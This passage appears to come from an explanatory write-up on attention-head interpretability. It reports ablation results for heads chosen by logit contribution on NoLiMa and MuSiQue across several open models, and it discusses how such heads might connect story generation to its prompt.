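To check whether the selected heads matter, Gema and colleagues used NoLiMa, a set of questions that require understanding a sentence in a long text instead of copying from it. They disabled heads by replacing each head's query with a fixed average, so the head could no longer adapt its attention to the question. They scored the answers with ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with the correct answer. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B.

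| How the 50 disabled heads were chosen | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| No heads disabled | 0.401 |
| Copying test, on NoLiMa questions | 0.337 |
| Copying test, on questions with literal answers | 0.292 |
| Attention weights, passage compared with the rest | 0.148 |
| Logit contributions, passage compared with the rest | 0.000 |

Disabling random heads never lowered the score below 0.358. Disabling the heads selected by the best earlier attention-based method left most of the model's performance intact, but the model failed completely without the heads selected by logit contribution.

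The fourth row is a control that makes the same comparison between the passage and the rest but replaces φ with the plain attention weight. It accounts for about half of the improvement over the copying test, from 0.292 to 0.148, and the information about what the head writes accounts for the other half. Much of the earlier method's weakness therefore came from requiring the attended word to match the output.

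The advantage of logit contributions also varies between models. For Qwen3-32B, disabling the heads chosen by logit contributions lowered ROUGE-L to 0.077, compared with 0.346 for the control. The two methods performed about equally well on Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3.1-32B. For Gemma-3-27B, the control did better: disabling its 20 chosen heads lowered ROUGE-L to 0.118, compared with 0.369 for logit contributions. Gema and colleagues conclude that including what a head writes mainly makes the selection more reliable. Because φ counts only a head's direct effect on the output, it can undervalue a head that works through later layers.

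Disabling heads that raise the score of the right answer is bound to lower that score, so Gema and colleagues also tested heads that contributed strongly to the answer but mostly from outside the relevant passage. Disabling those heads left performance close to normal. Disabling the top-scoring heads had little effect on simple arithmetic or questions about well-known facts, so these heads aren't just generally important. But they aren't exclusive to indirect answers, since disabling them also harmed literal copying in five of the six models, though less severely.

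Disabling 50 of these heads also reduced Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue, where each question requires facts from several paragraphs. But for the Gemma and OLMo models, disabling the heads from the copying test reduced accuracy on MuSiQue more than disabling these heads did.

### What this suggests for stories

A story rarely copies its prompt, so it is closer to the "Yuki" example than to translation. Gema and colleagues didn't test open-ended writing, but their formula helps explain how a static map could be useful there. A head with the same weights on the prompt at every step keeps adding the same vector o from the prompt, as a fixed row does in cross-attention. The direct effect of o on a possible next word y is uᵧ · o, which differs between words. If the effect is 0.8 for "sword" and −0.1 for "breeze", the head multiplies the odds of "sword" over "breeze" by e^0.9,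 or about 2.5, at every step. Whether a sword makes sense at that point depends on the rest of the model. The head's preference for "sword" would be visible in the logit contributions but not in the attention map.

Fan and colleagues' static map is compatible with this account, but also with a head that writes nothing relevant. The evidence from GPT-2's story continuations doesn't settle the question either, because Dong and colleagues averaged the attention to each prompt sentence over all heads and layers. That average could easily hide a few heads that follow particular parts of the prompt, as averaging can in translation.

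Logit-contribution scoring would need changes to answer this question. It requires a known answer and a known passage containing the relevant information, and a story has neither. Gema and colleagues also note that it may miss heads that gather information from many places, as a story model's heads might do with its prompt. A researcher could treat the whole prompt as the passage and the words of a human-written story as the answers. Disabling the highest-scoring heads and repeating the prompt-ranking test would then show whether the model uses them to connect the story to its prompt.
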